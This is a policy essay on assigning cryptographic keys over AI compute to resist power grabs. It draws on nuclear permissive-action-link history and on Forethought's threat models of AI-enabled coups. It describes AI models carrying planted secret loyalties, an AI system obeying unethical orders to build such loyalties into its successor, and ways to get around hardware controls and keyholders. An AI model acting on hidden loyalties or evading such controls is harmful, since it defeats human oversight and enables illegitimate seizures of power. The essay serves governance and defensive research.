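# Choosing the Keyholders of AI Compute to Fit the Power Grab They Must Stop

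## What a key to AI compute is, and who might hold one

Companies train and run their most capable AI models, known as frontier models, on large stocks of specialised chips in data centers. These chips and buildings are usually called compute. A compute key is a secret, usually a cryptographic signing key, that its holder must use before the chips will run some class of work, or before anyone can decrypt a finished model. A few researchers have suggested dividing such keys among several keyholders, so that no person, company or government could use a very large AI system alone. They have written more about the locking mechanism than about who should hold the keys. But if the danger is a seizure of power, much of the protection depends on who the keyholders are, because the person attempting it may already hold a key, or may be able to dismiss or threaten the people who do.

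Nobody controls frontier AI this way today. The evidence on compute keys comes from technical designs, policy papers and one small working prototype of the lock. The accounts of AI-assisted power grabs are hypothetical scenarios.

### Why the lock would go on the chips

AI development has three technical inputs: data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, but chips are not. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) bases its case for governing AI through hardware on this difference. Outsiders can detect the training of a frontier model because it takes thousands of chips in one cluster and a great deal of electricity. Because chips are physical objects, a seller or a state can keep them from someone. Officials can count them and the operations they perform. A handful of firms dominate the hard steps of making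 chips.

That last point matters most for keys, because someone has to build the lock into the chip or its enclosure, and few firms would need to agree. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that fewer than two dozen plants could make reasonably advanced chips as of 2023. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' Scientific Advisory Board, also treats compute as a promising place to check what developers do, because frontier AI requires it.

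This control over compute is not permanent. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that limits on training compute work only while advanced models need large, monitored clusters and models that people can train with less compute stay harmless. Distributed training, which spreads one job over many small sites, threatens the first condition. Ansari reports that startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. These models are small by frontier standards, but the method is improving.

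### How a chip could refuse a job

The basic tool is the digital signature. A keyholder keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Signing a message with the private key produces a number that anyone can check with the public key and nobody can feasibly forge without the private key. A manufacturer could store the keyholders' public keys permanently in each chip. An operator who wanted to start a large job would send the keyholders a description of the program, the number of chips, and how long it would run. Keyholders who agreed would sign the description. The chip, or a security processor beside it, would check the signatures and start the job only if enough keyholders had signed.

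"Enough" might mean all of them, any k out of n (a threshold rule), or a specific list of combinations, which cryptographers call an access structure. An authorised set is a group whose signatures suffice, and a blocking set is a group whose refusal makes every authorised set impossible. If any three of five keyholders can approve a run, any three can also prevent it by refusing. If all five must sign, any one of them can prevent it.

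The details of a compute key are easy to get wrong. *WADJET* (El-Hadedy, 2026) describes a prototype that puts a hardware gate in front of a small AI accelerator on an embedded chip. A separate board approves each job by sealing the complete list of instructions together with a sequence number. The gate opens the package, verifies all of it, checks that the number is newer than any it has accepted, marks the approval as used, and only then passes the instructions on. In tests with a language model, the gate let through all 21,000 jobs that the board had sealed, blocked all 14,700 forgeries and replays, and added about ten microseconds to each start. El-Hadedy also simulated the more obvious design, which checks instructions one at a time, and found that it ran jobs spliced together from two approved ones. Compute keys would face the same problem at a larger scale. Unless a signature covers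 the whole job and expires on use, an operator can save old approvals and recombine them.

The prototype has one approving authority, though. El-Hadedy assumes that no attacker controls its key, reset or configuration, and leaves physical attacks out of scope. Someone who has seized a data center can try to take control of all three and can also attempt physical attacks.

In a cluster, one doctored chip among thousands could do unlogged work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a possible solution in which each chip requires a certificate from its neighbours, signed by the outside verifier, showing that they are running the required software. To protect against physical tampering, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a design that seals the chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a "guarantee processor", which enforces the rules. If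 anyone breaks in, the design wipes the secrets on both the chip and the processor.

A valid signature proves only that the keyholders approved a description of the work. Somebody still has to verify that the work matches that description.

### Approving, stopping and decrypting

People often speak of "control over compute" as one thing. It covers at least three powers, and they fail in different ways.

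Keyholders approve a run by signing before it starts, and it cannot start without their approval. Once it is under way, they can no longer stop it unless each approval covers only a limited amount of computing and the operator needs another to continue.

A run can be stopped by a stop order or by the expiry of an operating licence. A stop order requires somebody to notice the problem, decide to act, and get a command through to machines whose owner may have cut the network cable. If no command arrives, the run continues. An operating licence is a signed, expiring permission without which a chip stops or slows down, so the run halts if nobody renews it. Someone seizing power can defeat a stop order by arresting the keyholders. Under a licence scheme, the same arrests leave the attacker with machines that will stop or slow down when their licences expire, and with a strong reason to make the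 prisoners sign. But with licences, a lost key or a broken link can also halt legitimate work, and a keyholder can threaten not to renew.

The power to stop AI models can be very different from the power to approve them, as a bill in the US Congress shows. *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (James, 2026) reported in July that the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order the throttling or full shutdown of models that cost $100 million or more to train, with fines of up to $20 million a day. The department alone would hold this power. It could work well against a reckless company, but it would do nothing against a president who directs the department, and such a president could use it against a company that would not cooperate.

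Decryption keys control access to the model itself. A trained model is a file of numbers called weights. A company can encrypt the file and split the decryption key, so that using the model takes several people's shares. But the weights must be decrypted somewhere for the chips to compute with them. The usual proposal is to do this in a trusted execution environment, an isolated region of a processor. *EnclaveX* (2026) explains in detail how such an environment shields code and data from the machine's own system software and can prove to a distant party what hardware and program are in use. Keyholders would release their shares only to a chip that gave this proof.

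This power is the least reversible of the three, because once someone has taken readable weights out of the enclosure, a keyholder's later refusal cannot get them back. The enclosures are also not yet strong enough against the attackers that matter most in a power grab. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) notes that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a separate processor's secure mode for part of their protection, and that commercial designs do not account for physical attacks. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) still lists a tamper-resistant module that holds an AI chip and guards its weights as a research goal, and reports leading firms' estimates that developing tamper resistance against states would take 18 months to 4 years.

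The powers also cover different things. A court that must approve every large training run has no power over a model that the company finished last year, and a coup might need only that model. An ally with a share of the decryption key for that model cannot block a new training run. Any account of who holds the keys therefore has to specify which keys it means.

### The shared start switch

The idea of dividing control over running an AI system predates the recent interest in chips. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) listed "shareable execution control" among 29 research directions.

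The best-known version of this idea comes from Sastry and colleagues. They imagine several parties jointly controlling a "start switch" for very large training runs and for the riskiest uses of finished models. Each party has a digital vote or veto, and the chips begin work only when all the required parties have signed through a multisignature protocol. For a domestic version, they suggest giving these rights to government regulators, independent auditors or an international body, and add that these parties need incentives to assess the risk accurately. They cite as a precedent the permissive action link, a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from being armed without a code held elsewhere.

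They call hardware enforcement of this kind "highly speculative" and think the start switch may be justified only in extreme scenarios. Their main worry is about vetoes. Shared control can be seen as diffusing power, because a lone actor can no longer impose enormous consequences on everyone else, but it can also be seen as concentrating power "in the hands of every party that has the right to veto". They point to cases where well-meant veto rights blocked useful projects, including some that served the aims the vetoes were meant to protect.

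Keyholders also need information about a run to judge it, but an operator will not want to show trade secrets to a rival government's official. Sastry and colleagues hope that zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to show that a statement is true without disclosing the data behind it, could help, but they present this as a subject for research.

Other proposals differ in who holds the keys. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would let the chips for a frontier run start only after all parties have approved the workload. Belfield distinguishes this from remote enforcement, where a single counterparty keeps renewing a certificate. In another version, described by Ansari, operating licences need approval from all, or a majority, of a chosen set of governments. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) sets out the principle that no government, vendor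 or regulator should control the enforcement layer alone. It also relays a warning from Lennart Heim, one of the lead authors with Sastry, that even allied countries may avoid buying chips that someone abroad can switch off.

Most of these writers were thinking of dangerous models and treaty violations. A keyholder who guards against a power grab has a harder job. An expert panel can judge in private whether a training run is technically risky, but deciding that a president or a chief executive is about to abuse a technically safe model is a political judgment, and the keyholder would have to make it under pressure from that person.

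### Six candidates

- **Lab officers** are executives, security chiefs, directors or staff representatives of the AI company. They know best what a run is for. The company's leadership can replace most of them.
- **The host government** is the government on whose territory the company or data center lies. It might act through a ministry, a regulator or a committee of the legislature, and these are much less alike than the single label implies. It has the force of law, and also police.
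- **Allied governments** sit outside the host's chain of command. The precedent that AI researchers cite is the Quebec Agreement of 1943, under which Britain and the United States promised not to use atomic weapons against others without each other's consent.
- **International bodies** would be treaty agencies, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency.
- **Courts** already authorise searches and wiretaps in advance, so a judge's signature on a compute request is less strange than it may sound.
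- **Citizens** could hold keys through a randomly selected panel, or as many small shares. Sastry and colleagues do not include them. The attraction is that no official appoints them and there may be too many to bribe or arrest quietly, but it is unclear how they would get the expertise or the secrets that the job requires.

Auditors fit under several of these headings. An auditor whom the company hires and can dismiss is closer to a lab officer than to a regulator, even if the auditor is independent under the contract.

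### Five grabs, three risk factors

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines why AI should make seizing power easier. It starts from the observation that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. AI that outperforms human experts at planning, hacking and weapons design could remove that dependence, and the paper identifies three ways this might happen.

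*Singular loyalty* means AI systems that openly obey one leader. An army that replaces soldiers with machines built to obey the head of state, even against the law, removes the people who might have refused illegal orders. *Secret loyalty* means systems that appear to serve an institution while working for someone else. A chief executive could have each generation of models build the secret loyalty into the next, until the military is using models that have it. *Exclusive access* means that a few people have far stronger AI than everyone else, and perhaps hide how strong it is.

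The three reinforce one another. For example, a leader with exclusive access to the best models can use them to plant loyalties that nobody else can find.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry most about power grabs by heads of AI projects, heads of state and military officials. Sorting the attempts by what the attacker controls on the first day helps in choosing keyholders. One of the five kinds is a self-coup, in which a leader who already holds office legally seizes unlawful power.

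| Grab | What the attacker starts with | Likely use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue insider | Working access to models or code, little formal authority | Steals weights, or slips a secret loyalty into a model |
| Company leadership | Authority over staff, chips and training | Keeps the strongest models to itself; sells secretly loyal systems to the state |
| Head of government (self-coup) | Lawful office, security forces, influence over regulators | Puts singularly loyal AI into the army and civil service |
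| Company and government together | Everything in the two rows above | Any of the three, with few insiders left to object |
| Armed or foreign force | Troops, or control of the ground under the data center | Takes machines and weights that others have built |

Compute keys act most directly on exclusive access. A chief executive who needs outside signatures for every large run cannot easily build a far stronger model that no outsider knows about. Singular loyalty is harder to prevent. A keyholder could refuse to approve a military model designed to put one person's orders above the law, but this works only if the keyholder sees the design and the refusal holds. A signature alone does little against secret loyalty, because the request would look proper. Forethought recommends audits that search a model, its training data and its code for hidden aims, and a keyholder would need the results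 of such an audit to know what they were approving.

### Where the keys stop working

Keyholders cannot stop a model from being run once it has been copied out of the data center. Running a finished model takes far less computing than training it, and a great deal of hardware has no keyholder, including every chip already in use and the chips that governments have lost track of. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers moved over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, equivalent to one or two leading AI supercomputers as of early 2026.

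A key to AI compute also can't stop AI that an army has already deployed, at least where drones and vehicles carry their own models and chips. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe four routes to a coup with military AI: a command structure that lets one person give the orders, secret loyalties, hacking, and the rapid secret construction of a private force. The first three begin with machines the army has already fielded. Only the last clearly needs a lot of new computing beforehand, to design the weapons, though an attacker might also want it to prepare the hacking. The attacker wouldn't need to control the whole army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when others could not intervene. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose separate safeguards for weapons, such as hard-coded off-switches and a rule that several people must approve orders to large groups of machines.

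Small jobs are a less obvious gap. A system that requires signatures only for jobs above some size will not cover fine-tuning, the short extra training that adjusts a finished model's behavior. Staff at AI companies fine-tune models all the time, and a short run might be enough to plant a loyalty in a model. Lowering the threshold would catch more of these runs, but judges or foreign ministries would then have to sign off on routine research.

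### What exists in late 2026

In April 2026 Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Ansari gave multiparty control of training runs the lowest rating, "speculative", and remarked, "No prototype exists." According to Ansari, nobody has worked out how to manage the keys, what happens when a signatory does not answer, who chooses the signatories, or how much delay the approvals would add.

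The components have improved since then. El-Hadedy's gate, from November, shows that hardware can enforce job-by-job approval by one authority on an embedded chip. Ansari, relying on earlier work, wrote that secure modes on AI chips could not yet protect a job spread over several chips. NVIDIA has since measured minimal slowdown from the secure mode on its Blackwell Ultra hardware while running a model of 397 billion parameters, which is too large for the memory of one chip. Protecting a job across several chips therefore appears to be becoming practical for trained models on a single server. Training across tens of thousands of chips is still much harder to protect.

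Checking that the work matches its description is less advanced. In August, Perrigo (2026) reported in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* that a small group of engineers was building technology to do this. On 1 December, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, judged in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the tools "aren't ready to deploy today".

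American politics has moved towards tracking and auditing. In 2025 Reuters reported that Representative Bill Foster wanted rules to keep chips from booting up without a proper export licence. That would have been a compute key of a sort, held only by the US government. The Chip Security Act, which Foster cosponsors, mainly concerns chips' location. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the draft contains no mandatory kill switch and leaves performance throttling to a later feasibility study. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) noted that Congress was still negotiating the act as part of the annual defence bill in mid-November 2026, with a final text due in December. Even location tracking, which is much simpler than shared approval, has met technical objections. The chip industry's association called it "potentially infeasible", while Nvidia's representatives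 told Foster privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

The leading companies have meanwhile accepted milder outside scrutiny. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball, 30 September) reported that six firms had signed a White House plan for internal controls and independent audits. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the firms are to hire the auditors by 31 December. An auditor can object to a training run, but nothing in the hardware will stop the company from going ahead.

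Ansari cites an estimate that controls built into chips would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and that those chips would take another 4 years to spread widely. Counting from now, they would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. A software version could come much sooner, since cloud companies already restrict what their customers run. But whoever administers the data center can remove it, and in most of the five power grabs the attacker employs that administrator or can give them orders.

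## Permissive action links and the people they were built to stop

The permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock on nuclear weapons, is the closest thing to a compute key that any government has widely used. Sastry and colleagues cite it as a precedent for their start switch. How good a precedent it is depends on who is trying to seize power, because American officials ordered the locks with certain people in mind and not others. The evidence in this section comes from nuclear history, much of it from declassified papers, and applies to AI only by analogy.

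### Token custody

Around 1960 the United States was stationing nuclear weapons with the forces of its European NATO allies. The allies supplied aircraft and missile crews, while American law was supposed to keep the warheads in American possession. In February 1960 a New York newspaper reported on a closed congressional hearing about this arrangement, and the story led the president to discuss custody of the weapons the same morning, according to Ramey's *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy*.

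Members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the nuclear program for Congress, toured the bases that November and December. Their chairman, Chet Holifield, later told General Lyman Lemnitzer in a closed session that the allies had custody of the weapons for practical purposes, and that "it was just a token custody on our part" (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1962). The committee worried most about countries with unstable governments. Harold Agnew, a physicist advising it, suggested an electronic device, with Americans holding the master control, to guard against seizure of the weapons or "a Colonel's Revolt".

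A State Department observer visited allied bases in April 1962 and described how the weapons were guarded in *Operation of NATO Stockpile Program* (1962). At air force sites, allied troops supplied the entire guard force, and the American custodians carried pistols only to protect themselves. At the Jupiter launch sites, three missiles stood upright with their warheads attached, ready to fire within fifteen minutes, and usually one American patrolled inside the fence. Another American, in the launching van, wore keys that the launch required, but someone determined could get that officer out of the way and eventually reach the electrical circuit. The Americans could not get at the warheads without help from the crew that operated the lowering equipment. The observer called American custody of the Jupiters "essentially symbolic" and concluded that allied forces could take the weapons whenever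 they felt they had to.

President Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending out more weapons until plans for locks were under way, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents. *White House Briefing for Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* (1962) records that by 1 May 1962 Kennedy had decided to resume sending out weapons.

### What Kennedy's science adviser promised

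In *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160*, dated 6 June 1962, President Kennedy ordered locks for all the nuclear weapons that the United States had sent or would send to NATO commands, whether American or allied troops held them. He attached a memorandum from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner. Wiesner listed four possible purposes for a lock, in rising order of technical difficulty, and was frank about the limits of the available hardware.

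| Purpose of the lock | What Wiesner expected |
|---|---|
| Stop a disturbed individual | Existing measures already helped; the lock would add "probably decisive" protection |
| Meet the legal and political requirements of American control | Outside the scope of the review |
| Stop American or allied troops from firing without orders, in a crisis or in combat | The lock would "certainly deter" them |
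| Make a weapon useless to an organized group or foreign power that seized it | Not fully possible until weapons could destroy themselves when someone tried to bypass the lock |

Allies come under more than one of these headings. An allied squadron tempted to fire in a crisis would lack the code and have little time to get around the lock, while an allied government that took a weapon to a laboratory would have all the time it needed. Wiesner thought the 1962 lock would work much better against the squadron than against the government, and he recommended research on self-destruction to deal with the second case.

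Wiesner also priced five programs. The cheapest, at $2.9 million, covered the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs for allied aircraft on quick alert. Kennedy chose the most expensive, which would cost about $23 million, take until August 1964, and cover every weapon assigned to NATO in Europe, including those in American hands.

Locks on nuclear weapons found support much more easily when they constrained someone else. Holifield's committee had wanted them on the allies' weapons but objected to putting them on American ships, where it thought they would only cause delay. General Earle Partridge's military task force had made a similar distinction in 1961. It judged the safeguards on weapons under American control adequate and recommended steps against seizure of those assigned to allied forces, according to OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence in Western Europe, 1954-1962,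 Part II*.

Steven Bellovin, a computer security researcher who has studied PALs from public sources, goes further in *The secret code is 00000000* (2004). He argues that the locks were a response to physical capture and had nothing to do with America's own launch officers, since Kennedy could never have persuaded Congress to accept a lock against them. This is too strong, because Wiesner's list names "our own" forces beside allied ones. But the order applied only to weapons for NATO, not to the bombers and missiles in the United States under Strategic Air Command, whose chief, General Thomas Power, frightened some fellow officers.

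*Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004) attributes the remark "I used to worry that General Power was not stable" to General Lauris Norstad, whom it describes as Power's deputy. Other accounts credit General Horace Wade, who served under Power. Wade is more likely to be the source, because Norstad was in Paris running NATO's forces for most of Power's time at Strategic Air Command.

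### How the lock works

A higher headquarters keeps the code for a PAL and sends it when it decides to use the weapon. In 1962 the lock was an electromechanical device that opened when a preset number was entered. Some bombs could not be fitted with one quickly, so technicians were to put an ordinary combination lock over the socket for the arming plug. The Davy Crockett, a missile small enough for front-line infantry, received no lock in the first program because nobody had hardware that fit it.

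Bellovin reports that later models use six- or twelve-digit codes and permanently disable the weapon after too many wrong entries. A six-digit code has only a million possible values, so without that limit a thief with a simple machine could try them all. Bellovin infers that the lock, inside a tamper-resistant skin, interrupts the high-voltage supply to the detonators. The secret needed to arm the weapon is not stored in the lock, so taking one apart would not reveal it.

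Bellovin's lesson for computer security is to find the "One True Mandatory Path" and block it. In a warhead protected by a permissive action link (PAL), that path is the electric current to the detonators. Without it the warhead cannot explode, regardless of who has it or why. The position of the lock matters as much as its strength. Bellovin distinguishes a PAL, which sits inside the bomb, from a use control system, which governs the missile carrying it. A thief who removes the warhead leaves the missile's lock behind. Likewise, a rule in a data center's management software is a use control, while a lock inside the chip is closer to a PAL. But even a lock inside the chip controls only that chip, and copied model weights will run on others.

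### Why the military objected, and what changed its mind

Officers resented the suggestion that the country could not trust them, and they feared that a lock might fail when they needed the weapon. Lemnitzer, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and about to take over NATO's forces, told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that communications in a nuclear war would be tenuous. If an explosion destroyed a headquarters, he said, American troops could be left with weapons that did not work. Holifield sympathized. At one base the committee had found that the link to NATO's commander in Paris ran over commercial and local telephone lines.

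Wiesner thought the lock would add little to this problem, because anyone who could send an order to fire could send the code with it, and a headquarters that could send neither had no control over its weapons anyway. This reasoning works if troops are never supposed to fire without an order. But in 1959 President Eisenhower approved instructions that let certain commanders use nuclear weapons against a major attack if they could not reach the president in time (Knight-Boyle 2025, *All the King's Weapons*). A lock would make that permission useless unless the commander also had the code.

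The plan allowed for that. Wiesner wrote that any level of command could hold the code, including the American custodian beside the weapon, and that this would restore "the state of readiness and control that exists today". Changing who held the code could therefore undo the whole benefit of the lock without anyone touching the hardware. Designers of compute keys should expect the same pressure. A company that fears delay will ask for spare keys on site, or for approvals that cover months of work, and the chips will look just as well protected afterwards.

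The best-known story of this kind is about the launch control on Minuteman missiles, which was a use control system, not a PAL. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, wrote that Strategic Air Command had set the unlocking code to eight zeros so that nothing could hold up a launch. The Air Force later told a congressional committee that no such code was ever used to enable a Minuteman. Bellovin found Blair's account unsurprising, given how much the Pentagon worried about malfunctions.

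The generals came to accept PALs because of where they needed to put their nuclear weapons. They expected any Soviet invasion of West Germany to begin with an armored attack that their troops could not hold at the border, and they planned to stop it with small nuclear weapons, including artillery shells and land mines. These weapons had to be near the front, with units that the attackers might overrun in the first hours. The Soviets could capture an unlocked weapon there, or a desperate junior officer might fire it. PALs let commanders put weapons in places that would otherwise have been too dangerous.

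The military accepted a restriction because it came with something the military wanted. Compute keys might need a similar bargain. For instance, a government could let companies build data centers in countries where it would otherwise forbid them, provided the chips there had locks. This would give companies a reason to accept locks abroad but not at home.

Even so, installation was slow. The National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) made the program a top government priority in March 1963. Bellovin reports that in 1974 some American weapons in Greece or Turkey still had no protection, and that the army and air force of one of those countries "apparently" had a standoff over American nuclear weapons that year. He does not say which country it was or whether the weapons in dispute had locks. If the story is true, the standoff was close to the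 colonels' revolt that the committee had feared in 1960, and it happened ten years after Wiesner expected the job to be finished.

In 1981 half the PALs were still mechanical combination locks. The navy's submarines came last. Until 1997 a crew that had lost contact with its commanders could still technically launch, Knight-Boyle notes. One government owned all these weapons and had a presidential order to lock the European ones, yet it took 35 years to cover the whole arsenal. Locks could spread faster among AI chips, because companies replace chips every few years while warheads last for decades, but no single owner can order a lock for every AI chip.

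### The person whose order supplies the code

None of this would have stopped a president. Knight-Boyle traces the president's sole authority over nuclear weapons to Harry Truman, who wanted to prevent their use and saw soldiers as the danger. In 1948 Truman refused to hand the bombs to the military, saying he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop one. That September a government policy paper left the decision to the president alone.

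For a time a separate civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, had custody of the bombs, while the armed forces had the aircraft. Officers argued that they needed instant access, and that the men who would use a bomb in battle needed to have handled, assembled and repaired it. Scientists replied that the early bombs were too complicated for soldiers to maintain. The military eventually won, and by 1959 it had full custody of all the weapons at its storage sites, as the Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978) recounts. Even while the commission had custody, it was no check on Truman, because he appointed all five commissioners and could order them to deliver the weapons.

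In today's system, the president carries a card with a code that proves who is calling. A command center checks the code, then sends the launch crews the order and the codes that unlock the missiles. This procedure establishes that the order comes from the president. A few senior officers must judge whether it is lawful and refuse it if it is not. The launch crews have almost no information for making that judgment.

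Five crews of two officers share control of 50 land-based missiles, and votes from any two crews are enough to launch them. An authorised set is therefore the command center's codes plus any two crews, and a launch is blocked only if at least four crews refuse. Presumably the threshold is so low because an attack might kill most of the crews. But a system that can work without most of its keyholders is also harder for them to stop by refusing.

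In November 1973 Richard Nixon told a group of congressmen that he could pick up a telephone and, 25 minutes later, 70 million people would be dead (Lewis and Tertrais, *The Finger on the Button*, 2019). The next year Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, alarmed by Nixon's behavior, told officers to come to him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger before acting on a launch order. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, took a similar step in the last weeks of Donald Trump's first term. Schlesinger and Milley were both trying to add a keyholder informally, but Knight-Boyle points out that nobody in the launch chain would have been obliged to obey either of them.

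Proposals for a formal second keyholder have made little progress. Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman suggest that the defense secretary certify that a launch order is valid and the attorney general that it is legal, except when the country is under attack. Knight-Boyle objects that the second person is usually someone the president appointed, that an unelected official would gain a veto over the commander-in-chief, and that the country might be unable to respond if the second person were dead, unreachable or disagreed. She reluctantly concludes that sole authority may be the best available way to control nuclear weapons.

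Her objections do not apply equally to compute. The objection about speed is the weakest. A president who learns of incoming missiles may have less than ten minutes to decide, but a training run that starts a week late does no comparable harm, although speed does matter for AI that helps run air defenses in a war. The constitutional objection is also much weaker when a private company owns the machines. But the objection about appointees still applies, because a compute key held by a minister whom the head of government can dismiss offers no more protection than a defense secretary's signature.

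Allies have done no better as a check on the president. The Quebec Agreement's promise of mutual consent lasted only three years, until Congress ended nuclear cooperation with Britain in 1946. Britain kept asking for a say and got weaker promises. In 1952 Truman's government agreed that any use of British bases would be a joint decision "in light of the circumstances prevailing at the time". In 1962 Britain and the United States told NATO that they would consult "if time permits". That same year Kennedy ordered physical locks on the weapons his allies held, but the allies never got a comparable lock on America's own arsenal.

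### Moscow and London

In almost every nuclear-armed state, the head of state alone has the authority to order nuclear use (Wellerstein, 2020). Governments differ more in how they control the people below the head of state.

The Soviet Union relied on people watching one another. Bellovin reports that the United States offered it PAL technology in 1971 and that it declined. It split control among the military, the KGB security service and a political officer. A rogue general would have needed the consent of two people who reported to other organizations, and engineering skill could not have replaced that consent. This arrangement is closer to a shared compute key than anything the Americans built. But all three chains of command ended in the same Communist Party leadership, so the arrangement could not check that leadership. It also did not protect against the chiefs acting together, as the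 defense minister and the head of the KGB did when they joined the attempted coup of August 1991.

The Soviet arsenal had electronic locks by the time the union broke up. Ukraine was left with the world's third-largest nuclear stockpile on its territory, but Russia controlled the codes and the command system. This is the clearest case of a lock keeping a host government from controlling weapons on its own soil, although Ukraine had other reasons for agreeing in 1994 to give them up.

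Britain trusts its submarine officers with its nuclear missiles. The missiles have no lock that needs a code from ashore, so a captain and crew who decided together to fire without the prime minister's order could physically do so. The navy has long regarded a lock as both a risk and an insult. Trusting the crew makes sense for a force that must be able to retaliate after an enemy has destroyed the government in London, but it depends on a small, carefully selected service with strong traditions, which an AI company founded a few years ago does not have.

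### Where the comparison with compute breaks down

A nuclear weapon is kept locked in the hope that it will never be used, so withholding the code disrupts nothing on an ordinary day. AI chips earn money only while they run, so every hour of refusal loses revenue, and the keyholders will hear complaints about it. They may also have to approve work so often that they stop reading the requests. The history of permissive action links offers little guidance on these problems, because no American president has released the codes in war.

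A warhead also explodes only once, and afterwards there is nothing to revoke, so PALs were designed for the moment before the first authorization. According to War on the Rocks, American safeguards concentrate on preventing use before the president authorizes it, and in a limited nuclear war the danger of an unauthorized launch grows after the first strike. With compute, most of the risk may come after the first authorization. Keyholders could approve a model for ordinary government work, and a president could use it for something else a month later. Preventing that requires permissions that expire and someone who checks how the model is being used, and the design of PALs doesn't show how to provide either.

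Ownership is the most important difference. The United States owned the warheads, designed the locks and kept the codes, and it imposed the locks on troops and allies who depended on it for the weapons. A PAL lets a central authority keep control of weapons that others physically hold. The start switch that Sastry and colleagues imagine would have to restrain the central authority too, and a company or government would have to install it on its own machines.

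PALs are therefore encouraging about two of the five power grabs. A rogue insider is much like the disturbed individual on Wiesner's list, and an armed or foreign force that captures a data center resembles the army that overruns a forward base, though chips do not yet have a warhead's defenses against tampering. If the keys are outside the company, its leadership could be in the allied squadron's position, with the machines but without the code. PALs were never meant to stop a president, and a head of government who directs the keyholders is in the president's position. So are a government and a company acting together when they hold enough keys between them.

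## How each kind of keyholder can be replaced, coerced or bypassed

James Schlesinger could ask officers to call him before they acted on a launch order from Richard Nixon, but Nixon could have dismissed him at any time. Compute keys have the same weakness if the person seizing power can dismiss a keyholder or do something similar. Five questions reveal most such weaknesses. Who appoints and dismisses the keyholder? Whose law and police can reach them? Can they see what they are approving? How fast can they act? What would they gain if the power grab succeeded? Since nobody holds keys to frontier AI yet, most of the evidence comes from recent pressure on judges and international officials.

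### Four ways around a keyholder

An attacker can *capture* a keyholder, who then signs willingly because of a bribe, a promised job or shared politics. The attacker can also *coerce* a keyholder who would rather refuse into signing. In a *lawful replacement*, the attacker dismisses the keyholder, or waits for the term to end, and appoints someone more agreeable. Or the attacker can *remove the need* for the keyholder by changing the list of keys that the chips accept, finding a spare key, or moving the work to chips without locks.

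A defense against one of these methods can make another easier. Long fixed terms make keyholders hard to replace, even after someone has bribed them. Living abroad puts a keyholder out of reach of the domestic police but doesn't make them harder to bribe. Neither precaution stops someone who can rewrite the list of accepted keys.

Designers would also have to decide whether a key belongs to a person or to an office. If it belongs to an office, it passes to the next occupant, so lawfully replacing the occupant is enough to change who controls it. If it belongs to a person, they need a recovery procedure in case that person dies or loses the key, and whoever runs the procedure can issue themselves a key.

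Some safeguards against abuse by keyholders also create bypasses. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers chips whose rules several states control together, and warns that those states might abuse their position. It suggests that the chips could always allow any work that particular authorities had once approved. That would protect users, but it would also let a president who had a model approved before a coup keep running it during the coup. The paper also suggests operating licences that any one of several major states could sign, so that chips would stop only if all of those states refused. A host government that was one of those states could then keep its own chips running without the others' consent.

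Arresting keyholders prevents them from issuing a stop order but doesn't provide a required signature, so an attacker who needs signatures has to keep the keyholder able to sign. However, if a keyholder went a long time without signing, ordinary work would halt too, and people with no stake in the power grab would start asking for a rule that let work continue without that keyholder's signature.

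Keyholders may still be worth having even if a determined leader could eventually get past them. Forethought argues that leaders might consider seizing power only when they see a clear opportunity, and each extra person to bribe or arrest makes the opportunity less clear.

### Lab officers and the host government

Lab officers can read the code and training data behind a request instead of relying on a summary, and they can refuse within minutes. But most of them depend on the company for their jobs, they live within reach of the host country's police, and those who own shares profit when the company does.

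They could also lose their influence long before any coup. In a hypothetical case from Forethought, a company builds an AI system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want ethical limits too, but management argues successfully that these would hurt productivity. The system will then follow unethical but legal orders, such as an order to plant a secret loyalty in the next model. If that system also prepares the requests that lab officers sign, the officers no longer see the work firsthand.

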